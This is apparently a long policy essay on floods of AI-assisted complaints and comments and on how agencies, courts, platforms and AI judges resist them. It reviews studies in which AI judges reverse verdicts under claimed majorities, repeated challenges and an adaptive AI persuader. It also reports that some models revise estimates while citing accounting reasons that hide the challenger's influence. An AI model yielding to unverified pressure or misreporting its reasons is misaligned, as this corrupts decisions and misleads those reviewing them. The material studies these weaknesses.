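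Models from autumn 2026 have done better on a different task. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave AI judges pairs of answers in which one was supposed to be better, then added a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse one. They called a judge biased if the claim clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed when they repeated the question. The claimed majority biased none of the five language models they tested by this measure: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

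The rule can miss small effects. The claim changed about 6 extra verdicts in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, too close to the threshold to count as a bias. The comparison with Hu and Qu is also loose, because choosing the better of two answers differs from deciding whether one item is harmful. This difference may partly explain the newer models' resistance.

Lukassen and colleagues found less resistance in typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The typical 2026 language model in the study cost 37 times as much per judgment. Claimed majorities biased five of the eight typed models, and a claimed majority of 90% moved all eight more than one of 60%. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, but they changed 26 and 27 extra verdicts per 100, compared with 6 for Qwen itself. A platform that replaced a resistant judge with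 a cheaper model built from it could lose the resistance without noticing.

In the tests with claimed majorities, fake citations, emotional wording and swapped answers, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. These shifts would still affect a platform that used the probability to decide which posts a moderator sees first.

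Size seems to help, at least in one set of experiments. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer from a group of seven peers, and how this changed when some of the peers rejected that answer.

| Allies among the seven peers | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
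| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Small and medium models mostly kept following the wrong answer until its supporters were about to lose their majority. Large models, with at least 27 billion parameters, conformed less with each added ally. The paper contrasts the smaller models with people, who usually need only one ally to resist the group. A campaign might therefore gain little against the smaller models by silencing the few dissenters in a discussion, since these models ignored isolated dissent.

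But size is a poor predictor of how often a particular model will give in to a majority. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of agents running Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the lowest share for any model, compared with 39% for the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The highest share was 90%, for a Llama model.

### What happens inside the judge

When an AI judge changes its verdict after reading a claim about other reviewers, the claim may have altered how the model assessed the item, or the model may only have repeated the answer it had just read. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked at the models' internal activity to distinguish these possibilities. They asked seven AI judges to score answers from 1 to 10, then changed details that should not affect the score, for example by adding a note that most earlier reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful.

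Claimed disapproval lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by an average of 1.56 points, the largest effect of any cue tested. Claimed approval also lowered them, by an average of nearly half a point. The note reported only other people's satisfaction, not a verdict, so copying a verdict can't alone explain the drop. Across cues in general, all seven judges lowered scores for unfavourable cues much more than they raised them for favourable ones. The penalty was smallest for GPT-4.1. The study included no judges from late 2026.

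As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same answer with and without a cue, and found that each kind of cue moved them in a characteristic direction. They then changed the hidden state directly:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the direction linked to the cue and α sets the strength. A positive α made the judge mark down a clean answer as if it contained the cue, while a negative α returned the score of an answer with the cue almost to what it was before the cue was added. A random direction of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect.

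This is good evidence that changes along that direction are enough to bias a score. It does not show that the bias always arises that way, and the internal tests covered only three mid-sized open models. The same measurements could help predict which judgments a cue would distort. On three unseen sets of questions, a detector using them ranked a distorted judgment and a fair one in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text.

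*Silent Dissent* reports that agents can yield to a majority while still carrying their original premise internally. This internal trace was weakest in the Llama model, which yielded most often. If the finding holds for AI judges, some may change their answer while keeping information that supports the old one, and a panel that counts only final answers would lose that information.

### Challenges after the verdict

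An appeal lets a campaign address the judge more than once. *Jagged Judges* tested nine frontier models from 2025 to early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After giving its verdict on a difficult item, a model faced up to ten turns of challenges. Some challenges were scripted, and others came from a second AI model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

| Challenge | Two-way verdicts changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
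|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Claimed expert disagreement | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Claimed agreement among other reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| All four in turn | 21.7% | 37.1% |
| Adaptive AI persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% |

The claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed was the most effective single challenge, ahead of a scripted counterargument. Repetition added less each time, and its effect levelled off after about four turns, but the adaptive persuader kept changing more verdicts until the end. A campaign in which people paste the same message would resemble the scripted challenges, while an AI agent that revises its case in response to each refusal would be closer to the adaptive persuader.

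The researchers also repeated the identical question, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments, none of which gave the models new information. These changes altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model, so random variation explains little of the effect of the challenges. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine models in these tests, but the fourth easiest to move under sustained pressure.

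Where the datasets supplied a correct answer, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader, so accuracy fell. If a judge starts out right 60% of the time and pressure overturns right and wrong verdicts equally often, 60% of the changes will be mistakes. The scripted results could therefore occur even if the models were no more willing to abandon correct answers than wrong ones.

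The items were deliberately harder than usual. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, scripted pressure changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, while the adaptive persuader was about as effective as on the harder items. The researchers did not test people with the same challenges, so the study does not show whether human judges would hold out longer.

The direction of the changes depended on the answer format. Models tended to switch to the stricter verdict when they had to choose between two, as in Hu and Qu's experiment, but tended to become more lenient when they used a five-point scale. This is another reason not to assume that AI judges always err on the side of removal.

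Disagreement among the nine models before any challenge best predicted an unstable verdict. Like referees, the newer judges were most affected by pressure in cases that were already close. Lukassen and colleagues saw the same pattern in typed decision models. In most of their tests, 30% of verdicts with a confidence below 60% changed, compared with 3% of those above 90%.

It also matters whether a judge sees an opposing view as a reply or as one of two submissions. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. They then showed each model a different answer from another model, either as a user's rebuttal or side by side with its own answer for it to choose between. The models accepted the opposing answer more often when it came as a rebuttal. Casual remarks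 also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the remarks gave little or no reason.

Later models differ in whether they yield more to an argument made in conversation. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave AI judges a legal argument against their earlier verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, reversed 11% of its verdicts when it saw only the argument, and 55% when it also saw its own earlier answer in a conversation. With the same change, GPT-5.1's reversal rate at medium reasoning effort fell from 17% to 11%. For some models, an appeal conducted as a conversation is therefore riskier than a fresh hearing on the same papers.

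### Partners, peers and clients

In all these experiments, it mattered who seemed to be speaking. Wang tested this in an audit, where the client has an interest in the result. A model played a senior associate on an audit team, a rank below partner, and estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. Someone then told the model, without giving a reason, that its estimate was too high or too low.

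The experiment covered 9,050 challenges across twelve settings of late-2026 models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families. The partner in charge of the audit significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings. A colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm each did so in seven.

The client's finance chief had much less success. When the finance chief pushed towards management's figure, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 at every setting never lowered their estimates. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered its estimate in about a third of trials, and the two Qwen settings did so in about a quarter. Some models did accept the finance chief's view when it went against the client's interest, and Gemma 4 with reasoning on did so every time.

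The partner moved Gemma 4 with reasoning by 67% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's, but moved GPT-6 Astra by only about 1%, which could be chance. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their estimates almost only in the cautious direction, while most of the other models moved in both directions.

The outside reviewer influenced the models about as much as the colleague did, so Wang concludes that the models distinguish between people with a stake in the result and people without one. That distinction is sensible, but it protects a judge only if the judge knows who has a stake, which astroturfing hides. It also doesn't protect against someone who has no stake but is wrong.

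Hints of a promotion, or of a job with the client, never made a model yield more. Compared with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, they reduced movement by an average of 5.8% of the gap, and many models' responses described the hint as a threat to their independence. The hints also praised the model's work, and praise alone seemed to make some models yield less, so the reduction may not come from the offer itself. Even so, the hints had no effect comparable to that of career pressure on elected judges.

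Human auditors in earlier experiments did lean towards the client's wishes, up to a point. Wang cites these results but had no human participants, and the earlier tasks were different, so the contrast with the models is suggestive at best. The study also had no correct answer to compare with the estimates, so it could measure how far the models' estimates moved but not whether they became less accurate.

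The models' written explanations make such influence hard to detect. When a model revised its estimate, it usually recalculated the figure from the case papers, and it mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. An official who later read the file would see an accounting reason for the change, even though someone's unsupported opinion had prompted it.

### Better arguments and more arguments

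A hearing is pointless if argument cannot change the adjudicator's decision. Wang's models responded to the client's evidence, although they did not respond to the finance chief's opinion. When management's explanation came with three supporting documents, the models' answers moved significantly towards management's figure in eleven of the twelve settings, in many of them by more than 40% of the gap.

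Legal disputes are harder to assess because experts may disagree about the right answer. Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty judge set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and smaller models, then decided the cases. Each advocate argued randomly assigned sides, so it would win about half the time if only the merits mattered.

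Every judge favoured some advocates over others. Depending on the judge, the more successful advocate in each pairing won an average of 58% to 70% of cases. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. A party with a better AI model to write its argument would have an advantage regardless of the merits of its case.

Part of that advantage may be legitimate, since a better advocate can find a legal point that the other misses. To check, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. In all eight head-to-head comparisons, the advocate with the summary beat the same model without it, usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore made some difference, but it didn't explain most of the gap between strong and weak advocates.

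Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, little better than chance. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The AI judges were evidently responding to something these two graduates did not value, but two people who disagree this often are a weak standard for deciding whether the judges were wrong.

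The number of points in a submission had no consistent effect. Eight of the twenty judges showed a clear preference. Five of them, including all four versions of Qwen3, favored the side with more points, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1 favored the side with fewer. The effects were modest, and the side with more points won between 43% and 59% of the time, depending on the judge. Submissions that mixed different types of legal argument did slightly better with most judges, but the difference was significant for only three.

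The order of the arguments, which has no legal relevance, often mattered more. Reversing it changed the winner in 11% of cases for the steadiest judges and 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 nano scored as the least persuadable judge on Suttle and Lillis's main measure, but it seems to have been poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and it changed its verdict 82% of the time when it heard only one side. A low persuadability score can therefore indicate either a firm judge or a nearly random one.

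Adding arguments to a submission is also different from adding supporters, because only a new argument gives the judge something new to check. *Jagged Judges* found that a claim about three other reviewers changed more verdicts than a counterargument did, which is worrying when the judge cannot verify the reviewers. A judge that gives more weight to arguments than to the number of supporters can still be misled. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, models were more likely to accept a rebuttal that included detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning led to the wrong answer.

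## Sorting and limiting what comes in

An invented claim about other reviewers cannot change an AI judge's verdict if it never reaches the judge. Agencies, courts and platforms can therefore reduce some pressure before a case gets to the adjudicator. But a measure that keeps out a campaign usually also keeps out some people with good claims.

### Checking for a real person

Email confirmation is the cheapest identity check. The site sends a link to the address given and accepts the submission only after someone clicks it. This stops a person who types in random addresses, but not one who owns a domain and can create thousands of working mailboxes. It also doesn't protect people whose names an organizer uses without permission, because the organizer can pair a real name with a mailbox that the person never sees.

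Another common check is a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, suggested such tests for comment websites in Recommendation 2021-1 (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2021). But Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably separate people from software. Japanese officials instead used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation on energy policy. Weiss got around a similar block in Idaho by switching addresses. People in a library or an office may also all share one address.

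A government digital identity is much harder to fake. It ties each submission to a registered person, so software can enforce a limit per person. More than 100 jurisdictions have some such system, though Schmitz and colleagues note that they vary greatly in maturity. But an employee who wants to report a danger at work may have good reason not to use one.

Proof of personhood is meant to avoid that problem. An issuer gives each person a single credential, for example after an iris scan or an in-person check of documents. When the person uses it on a website, cryptography produces a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but doesn't match the person's pseudonyms elsewhere. The site can then refuse a second comment from the same person without learning who that person is. People can still lend or sell their credentials, and everyone has to trust the issuer not to give anyone more than one.

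| Check | What passing it shows | Who can still get through | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Somebody controls the mailbox | Anyone with many mailboxes | People without email |
| CAPTCHA | Somebody or something solved a puzzle | Capable software, hired solvers | Some blind and deafblind people |
| Digital identity | A registered person logged in | Organized real people | People without documents, whistleblowers |
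| Proof of personhood | The holder of a unique credential took part | Organized real people, buyers of credentials | People who can't or won't enrol |

Better identity checks would have spared the South Coast air district from asking senders whether the emails were really theirs. But if every sender had been real, even a perfect check would not have removed any emails. Similarly, a limit of one comment per person has no effect on 20,000 supporters who send one each. Identity checks can make a count of people more accurate, but an adjudicator still has to decide whether a count is relevant.

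### Grouping copies and grouping arguments

In 2026 a go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease. Its operator appealed for help on social media, and supporters using AI sent the city council 3,682 submissions. The previous record was 800. According to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, a blog post by a group that promotes new methods of public participation, the operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged about 94 words, and one person reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute could finish them all in about 24 hours. Staff would therefore have to spend most of the 45 days logging, sorting and answering them, and software can do much of the sorting.

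The usual way to find copies is to measure how much text two letters share. A program removes punctuation and capital letters, then breaks each letter into every run of, say, three consecutive words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two letters, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs they contain between them. Take the sentence "The proposed fee would make a new furnace too expensive for my family". It has 13 words and therefore 11 runs. Changing "furnace" to "heater" alters three of them, so the two versions share eight runs out of 14 and J is 0.57. In a 200-word letter with no repeated runs, the same change leaves 195 shared runs out of 201, and J is 0.97. Eight such changes, spread well apart, would still leave it at 0.78. A program that groups letters scoring above 0.7 would therefore catch simple synonym-swapping.

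Comparing every pair is slow, because 20,000 letters make almost 200 million pairs. MinHash gives every run of words a random-looking number and records the smallest number in each letter. Every run in the two letters is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the letters' smallest numbers match only if that run appears in both, so the chance of a match is J. Repeating this with a few hundred numberings gives each letter a short fingerprint. The program then fully compares only the letters whose fingerprints partly match.

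Suppose a chatbot rewrites the sentence as "My household cannot afford to replace its heating if you add this charge". The new version makes the same point but shares no three-word run with the original, so J is zero.

Clustering by argument can still connect the two. A program first splits each letter into separate claims. A language model then turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. The program measures the similarity of two lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

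cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction. The program groups claims that lie close together. Staff read examples from each group, write down its argument, and look separately at claims that fit no group. AI rewording does less damage to this method because the campaign wants the agency to receive a particular message. AI can change every word of the furnace letter, but the letter still has to object to the cost.

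Both methods can make serious mistakes. The first treats two letters as near-copies even if their only difference is that one says "support" and the other says "oppose", and embeddings can also place opposite claims close together. Clustering can also hide useful facts. A landlord who explains that a new heater would require $9,000 of rewiring may be grouped with thousands of people who say only that heaters are expensive. Staff therefore need to search separately for figures, documents and first-hand accounts before they set a group aside. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities in Germany and Japan had dismissed some AI-assisted consultation responses in batches, which saves time but risks missing whatever was different about an individual letter.

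An organizer can also ask a chatbot to give every letter a different reason. That would produce more clusters, but each new reason would have to be relevant, and staff could check it. Invented personal experience is harder to deal with because a similarity score can't show whether the experience happened.

RadicalxChange wants congressional offices to use software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. It says that 10,000 letters making the same point would then count as one view, so a campaign would have to invent many different kinds of people. The aim is sensible, but the best-known tools of this kind, such as the one used in Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations, ask participants to vote on one another's statements. Letters don't show how their writers would vote on anything else. The group also relies on checks of where messages come from to catch invented diversity,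 so offices would still face the problem of verifying identity. It has proposed a trial in five to ten volunteer offices to measure staff time saved and the accuracy of the summaries. This would be more informative than the group's assurance that the method already works.

### What AI-text detectors add

If an agency tries to skip the sorting by using a detector for AI-written text, it may flag many real comments. Suppose 10% of 20,000 comments are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the real comments. It would flag 1,900 of the 2,000 fakes and 900 of the 18,000 real comments, so about a third of the 2,800 flagged comments would be real.

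More generally, if b is the share of comments that are fake, d the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of real comments that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged comments that are real is

(1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bd)

The result depends heavily on b, which the agency doesn't know.

| Share of comments that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real comments flagged | Share of flagged comments that are real |
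|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 990 | 84% |
| 10% | 1,900 | 900 | 32% |
| 50% | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

A detector with the same accuracy is therefore much more dangerous to honest people on a quiet docket than during a flood of fake comments. When a tenth of comments are fake, keeping real comments to 1% of those flagged would require the detector to wrongly flag no more than about one real comment in 940.

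Even these figures overstate how well detectors find fakes, because they treat "written by AI" and "fake" as the same thing. Suppose that 30% of the real commenters used a chatbot to help them write, that all the fakes are AI-written, and that the detector catches 95% of AI text. It would flag 5,130 real comments written with AI and another 630 written without it. Three-quarters of all flagged comments would come from real people, and in most of those cases the detector would be right that AI was used. A forger who pastes a human-written template under stolen names would pass easily.

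The mistakes are also unlikely to affect all writers equally. Early detectors often labelled essays by people writing in a second language as AI-written, partly because those writers used simpler and more predictable wording. An agency that discarded flagged comments could silence the people who most needed help with their English. It could more safely use flags to choose which factual claims to check first, since a false alarm would then waste staff time, but the comment would still be considered.

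### American rules on mass comments

Recommendation 2021-1 distinguishes between mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments filed in the name of someone who didn't send them. It suggests a shared program for finding duplicates and lets agencies post one copy of an identical letter. The public total should still include every copy, and people should be able to confirm that their comment arrived. People whose names were misused should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous.

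The Administrative Conference of the United States says that if an agency relies on a comment it knows was submitted under a false name, the agency should keep an anonymous version in the docket. Agencies don't have to follow this recommendation, in which the Conference takes no position on how much weight the number of comments deserves.

Before the Administrative Conference adopted the text, campaign groups quoted by Free Press welcomed its attempt to distinguish real comments from fake ones but feared it might still portray mass participation as a disruption. The final version says that widespread participation, including through mass comments, is not in itself a problem. Posting a single copy of a campaign's letter saves readers time, but it makes participation less visible, and supporters who look for a letter with their own name on it may not find one. Marcum and Haddad found that the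 Environmental Protection Agency had posted 47 representative letters for campaigns on its 2026 rule about protected waters.

In July 2026 Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would turn some of this advice into law. As introduced, the bill would require agencies to verify as far as possible that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments where practicable. Agencies could post one sample from each campaign if they stated how many submissions it represented. The bill calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and would not change how agencies consider them.

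The human check doesn't match the bill's definition of a computer-generated comment, which depends on whether software primarily generated the substance. Someone who pastes in a letter written by a chatbot therefore passes the check while submitting a computer-generated comment. A charity's software might fail the check when it forwards a supporter's own words. Regulations.gov already lets organizations submit comments in bulk through software, so the effect on ordinary campaigns would depend on how the White House budget office told agencies to carry out the check.

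The bill's timetable is also awkward, because agencies might have to write rules for computer-generated comments before they knew how to identify them. Agencies would need a policy on such comments within a year of the bill becoming law, but the Government Accountability Office would have two years to recommend ways of identifying them. The House oversight committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 reports that only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against.

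The Administrative Conference is also revisiting the subject. In October 2026 it asked the public how agencies handle comments, with replies due by December 28, according to PolicyRisk's *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations* (2026). The project covers agency staff, contractors and AI tools. *ACUS Update* (2026), on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, says the consultants' work will go to a meeting of the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028. Agencies that face a flood of comments before then will have to rely on the Conference's 2021 advice, which it wrote before chatbots were in common use.

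### People who keep filing

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act limits submissions by sender. An online platform must warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It must assess each case individually, considering the number of unfounded submissions, their share of everything the person sent, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

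The share of baseless notices matters because careful people who report a lot also make mistakes. If one person sends 1,000 notices and another sends 12, and each sends ten baseless ones, their error rates are 1% and 83%. A limit based only on the number of baseless notices would treat them alike. A notice can also fail without being manifestly unfounded. The three civil society groups that brought more than 1,000 disputes to Appeals Centre Europe lost about a third of them, but that alone would not justify suspending the groups.

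A brigade can avoid the rule by dividing its notices among many people. If 500 people each send one false notice about the same post, none of them files frequently. A platform could treat the 500 as a group, but it would need evidence that they had acted together, since many people may independently report a post because it is illegal. Article 23 covers notices made through the Act's procedure for illegal content and complaints made through the platform's internal appeals system. It does not appear to cover reports that a post breaks only the platform's own rules, and many brigades use such reports.

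Courts in England and Wales use a similar remedy against people who repeatedly bring hopeless cases. A judge can make a civil restraint order, which requires the person to get permission before filing again but still lets them bring a sound claim. Like Article 23, these orders work best against one determined person and poorly against a crowd.

### Fees, deposits and lotteries

Fees apply to everyone who files, including members of a crowd who each file only once. They are also quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom-of-information requests after a surge of AI-written ones. Governments added fees or other obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. The researchers expect such measures to contain most floods, but doubt that they will deter people determined to do harm.

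A flat fee deters sound claims for small sums along with weak ones, yet weak claims for large sums still get through. Someone with a 5% chance of winning £10,000 would still pay £200 to file, because that chance is worth £500 on average. A rich organizer can also reimburse supporters for the fee. A $1 fee on 20,000 comments would add only $20,000 to the cost of a campaign, compared with the $4.2 million that broadband companies spent on the net neutrality docket.

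From 2013, workers in Britain had to pay up to £1,200 to take an employment tribunal claim through to a hearing, and the number of claims fell by roughly two-thirds. If the fees had mainly discouraged bad claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. The UK Supreme Court noted that a smaller share did, and in 2017 it ruled the fees unlawful because they prevented access to justice. The comparison is imperfect because in 2014 the government also began requiring people to contact a conciliation service before filing, which may have settled some strong claims early. Even so, the fees reduced the workload without visibly improving the quality of the remaining claims.

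A refundable deposit should discriminate better. Suppose a claimant has a chance p of winning an amount V and loses a deposit D only if the claim fails. Filing pays when

pV > (1 − p)D

A £200 deposit deters someone with a 5% chance of winning £500, who expects to gain £25 and lose £190, but not someone with a 90% chance of recovering £150, who expects to gain £135 and lose £20. It doesn't stop weak claims for very large sums, and it shuts out anyone who can't find £200. British employment judges can order a deposit of up to £1,000 for an argument that has little reasonable prospect of success, but they must ask what the person can afford. This is fairer than charging everyone, but it saves less work because a judge has to examine the case first.

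A public body can also change who profits from filing. When AI-assisted objections to property valuations surged in the Netherlands, the government stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain requests. Homeowners kept the right to object, but the firms had less reason to produce objections in bulk.

An office that cannot deal with everything has to choose an order. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for dealing with government, argues that the office should choose its criteria openly instead of letting difficulty determine the order. The UK's information regulator gives priority to freedom-of-information complaints with a wider public benefit. That makes sense for a journalist's request about water quality, but a person who needs one document for a private dispute may wait a long time. Whoever defines "public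 benefit" also gains considerable power over the queue.

The British Academy, which funds research, uses a partial lottery. Assessors score the applications, and the Academy draws winners at random from those above a cutoff. Nobody has to make ever finer distinctions, and better prose doesn't help an application once it has passed the cutoff. But a lottery is vulnerable to repeat entries. If each eligible application has a 20% chance, five nearly identical ones under different names have a 67% chance of at least one win, assuming independent draws. An organizer with many names would benefit most, so the lottery needs an identity check. Lotteries also suit grants better than legal rights. A tribunal could draw lots to decide which of several equally urgent claims to hear first, but not to decide which sound claims to reject.

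### When the fee becomes the weapon

Fees can also create pressure when the other side has to pay them. Many American companies require customers and workers to settle disputes through private arbitration and forbid them to join together in a class action. Because few people would pay thousands of dollars to pursue a small claim, the companies usually agree to cover most of the arbitration fees, which costs them little as long as hardly anyone files.

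In 2020 Uber Eats dropped delivery fees on orders from some Black-owned restaurants. A law firm then filed arbitration demands for more than 31,000 customers, who said that charging them for deliveries from other restaurants was racial discrimination. The American Arbitration Association charged Uber more than $90 million in fees, or about $2,900 a claim. Uber went to court to block the fees, and in 2022 a New York appeals court refused, pointing out that Uber had chosen to rule out class actions.

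The fees give a company a reason to settle regardless of the merits. Let F be the fee for hearing one claim, A the possible award and p the customer's chance of winning. Leaving aside lawyers' costs, the company saves money by settling for anything below

F + pA

If F is $2,900 and A is $50, a claim's chance of success barely changes what the company would pay to settle it. A claim with a 1% chance is worth settling for up to $2,900.50, and one with a 90% chance for up to $2,945.

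Mass arbitration isn't necessarily an abuse, because filing together may be the only way for people with small but sound claims to make a company respond. In the same year as the Uber Eats campaign, a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate claims by more than 5,000 couriers that it had wrongly classed them as contractors. DoorDash had refused to pay the $1,900 fee for each claim and wanted to resolve the matter as a class, although it had denied the couriers that option in its own contracts.

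Batching can reduce the fees, but a company can also use it to delay claims. Verizon's customer agreement allowed only ten similar claims to go forward at a time. With about 2,700 customers waiting and seven months for each batch, the last ones would have waited more than 150 years. A federal judge declined to enforce the agreement in 2022. Two years later, a federal appeals court rejected a Ticketmaster arrangement in which rulings in a few test cases would bind other customers who had no chance to take part.

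A fairer way to batch cases would give everyone notice, use test cases that represent the whole group and let people show why their own case is different. The American Arbitration Association took a partial step in this direction in 2024, when it introduced a flat fee to open a mass filing and an early stage in which one arbitrator can deal with preliminary objections before the company owes most of the fees for individual cases. This reduces the leverage of hopeless claims while still allowing the others to proceed.

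### People the barriers keep out

Schmitz and colleagues warn that obstacles deter poorer people, those with few digital skills and other vulnerable people more than everyone else. A fee that is trivial for a company may equal a week's food for a benefit claimant, and in many places it would be illegal to charge for a welfare application. In-person appointments are difficult for people who live far away or can't leave home. Disabled people can face several barriers at once, such as a puzzle that doesn't work with a screen reader and a detector that flags the letter a chatbot helped them write. A professional campaign can pay staff to deal with all of these obstacles.

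The objection is strongest when people are claiming something they need and are entitled to. If an office must limit the number of these claims, it can waive fees for people on low incomes and accept claims by telephone or on paper. These exceptions take staff time and a campaign can exploit them, but without them the office shortens its queue by turning away the people it exists to serve.

A better reply is to reduce the need to file. mySociety's site WhatDoTheyKnow publishes freedom-of-information requests together with the answers, so others with the same question can read the answer instead of filing their own request. Its site FixMyStreet does much the same for reports of potholes. mySociety argues that making access easier can lower the total workload, because one person's request also helps others. This reasoning is convincing for questions that have one public answer. However, the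 charity has an interest in promoting its own sites and gives no figure for how many requests they prevent.

Dealing with the shared cause of many complaints can save more work. If a bank wrongly charges 10,000 customers the same fee, an ombudsman can investigate once and tell the bank to refund them all, which removes the reason for 10,000 separate complaints. mySociety wants ombudsmen and members of Parliament to do more of this, using statistics on what people are complaining about. A public body can also fill in forms with information it already holds, or pay a benefit without waiting for an application.

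This won't help when each case depends on its own facts, such as why an employer dismissed one particular worker. It also won't stop people who file to cause delay, since they don't want the answer. Redesigning a service can take years and may require new laws, whereas an office can impose a fee or close an online form during the surge. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had redesigned something in 13 of their 84 cases, but all the changes were small. In South Korea's online civil courts, for example, a new service checks whether case numbers are genuine, which catches invented precedents without filers having to say who wrote the filing or pay to submit it.

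## Keeping the decision independent of numbers

Twenty thousand real people who send one letter each can pass an identity check, pay a small fee and stay within any per-person limit. The adjudicator has to use whatever is informative in their letters without giving weight to how many people sent them. Courts have the oldest rules for doing this, but researchers have tested few of them directly, so the support for several is mainly reasoning.

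### Rules that courts use

A closed record limits the decision to material that both sides have had a chance to answer, which is meant to keep out publicity and last-minute surges of messages. Cohen and her colleagues list related rules. Many common law countries restrict public comment on pending cases. The United States protects such comment as free speech, but its states often limit what lawyers may say about a case outside court. Judges also tell jurors not to read about the trial, and a defendant can ask to move the trial to another state.

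The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for these remedies. Sentences in French courts changed after the previous evening's news, so irrelevant publicity can affect rulings. Jurors and judges tend to overestimate how well they can disregard what they know, so keeping material away from them is probably safer than telling them to ignore it. A moderator's closed record could contain the disputed post, its context, the rule and the specific objections, but not the number of complaints.

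A ban on private contact blocks quiet lobbying. In formal hearings before US federal agencies, the law forbids interested outsiders from privately discussing the merits with the people deciding the case. An official who receives such a message must put it on the public record. The argument for a ban is that opponents can correct a false claim only if they hear it. Research linking White House meetings to changes in rules suggests that access matters, but it doesn't test whether a ban works. A ban does little against someone willing to break the law by threatening an official.

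Written reasons reduce the advantage of repetition if the adjudicator answers each distinct argument once. If twenty thousand letters are about the cost of a furnace and one is about $9,000 of rewiring, the adjudicator needs to write two answers. Written reasons also make mistakes easier to prove. This should make adjudicators harder to sway, because football crowds seem to influence referees mainly on debatable calls, where mistakes are hard to prove. Federal agencies, which must give reasons, show little visible response to the number of comments, but they differ from elected boards in too many other ways to show that giving reasons is the cause.

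The audience for the reasons also matters. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it. An adjudicator should therefore write for a reviewing court or a senior colleague, not for the crowd. Even then, an adjudicator can give in to pressure first and find a respectable reason afterwards.

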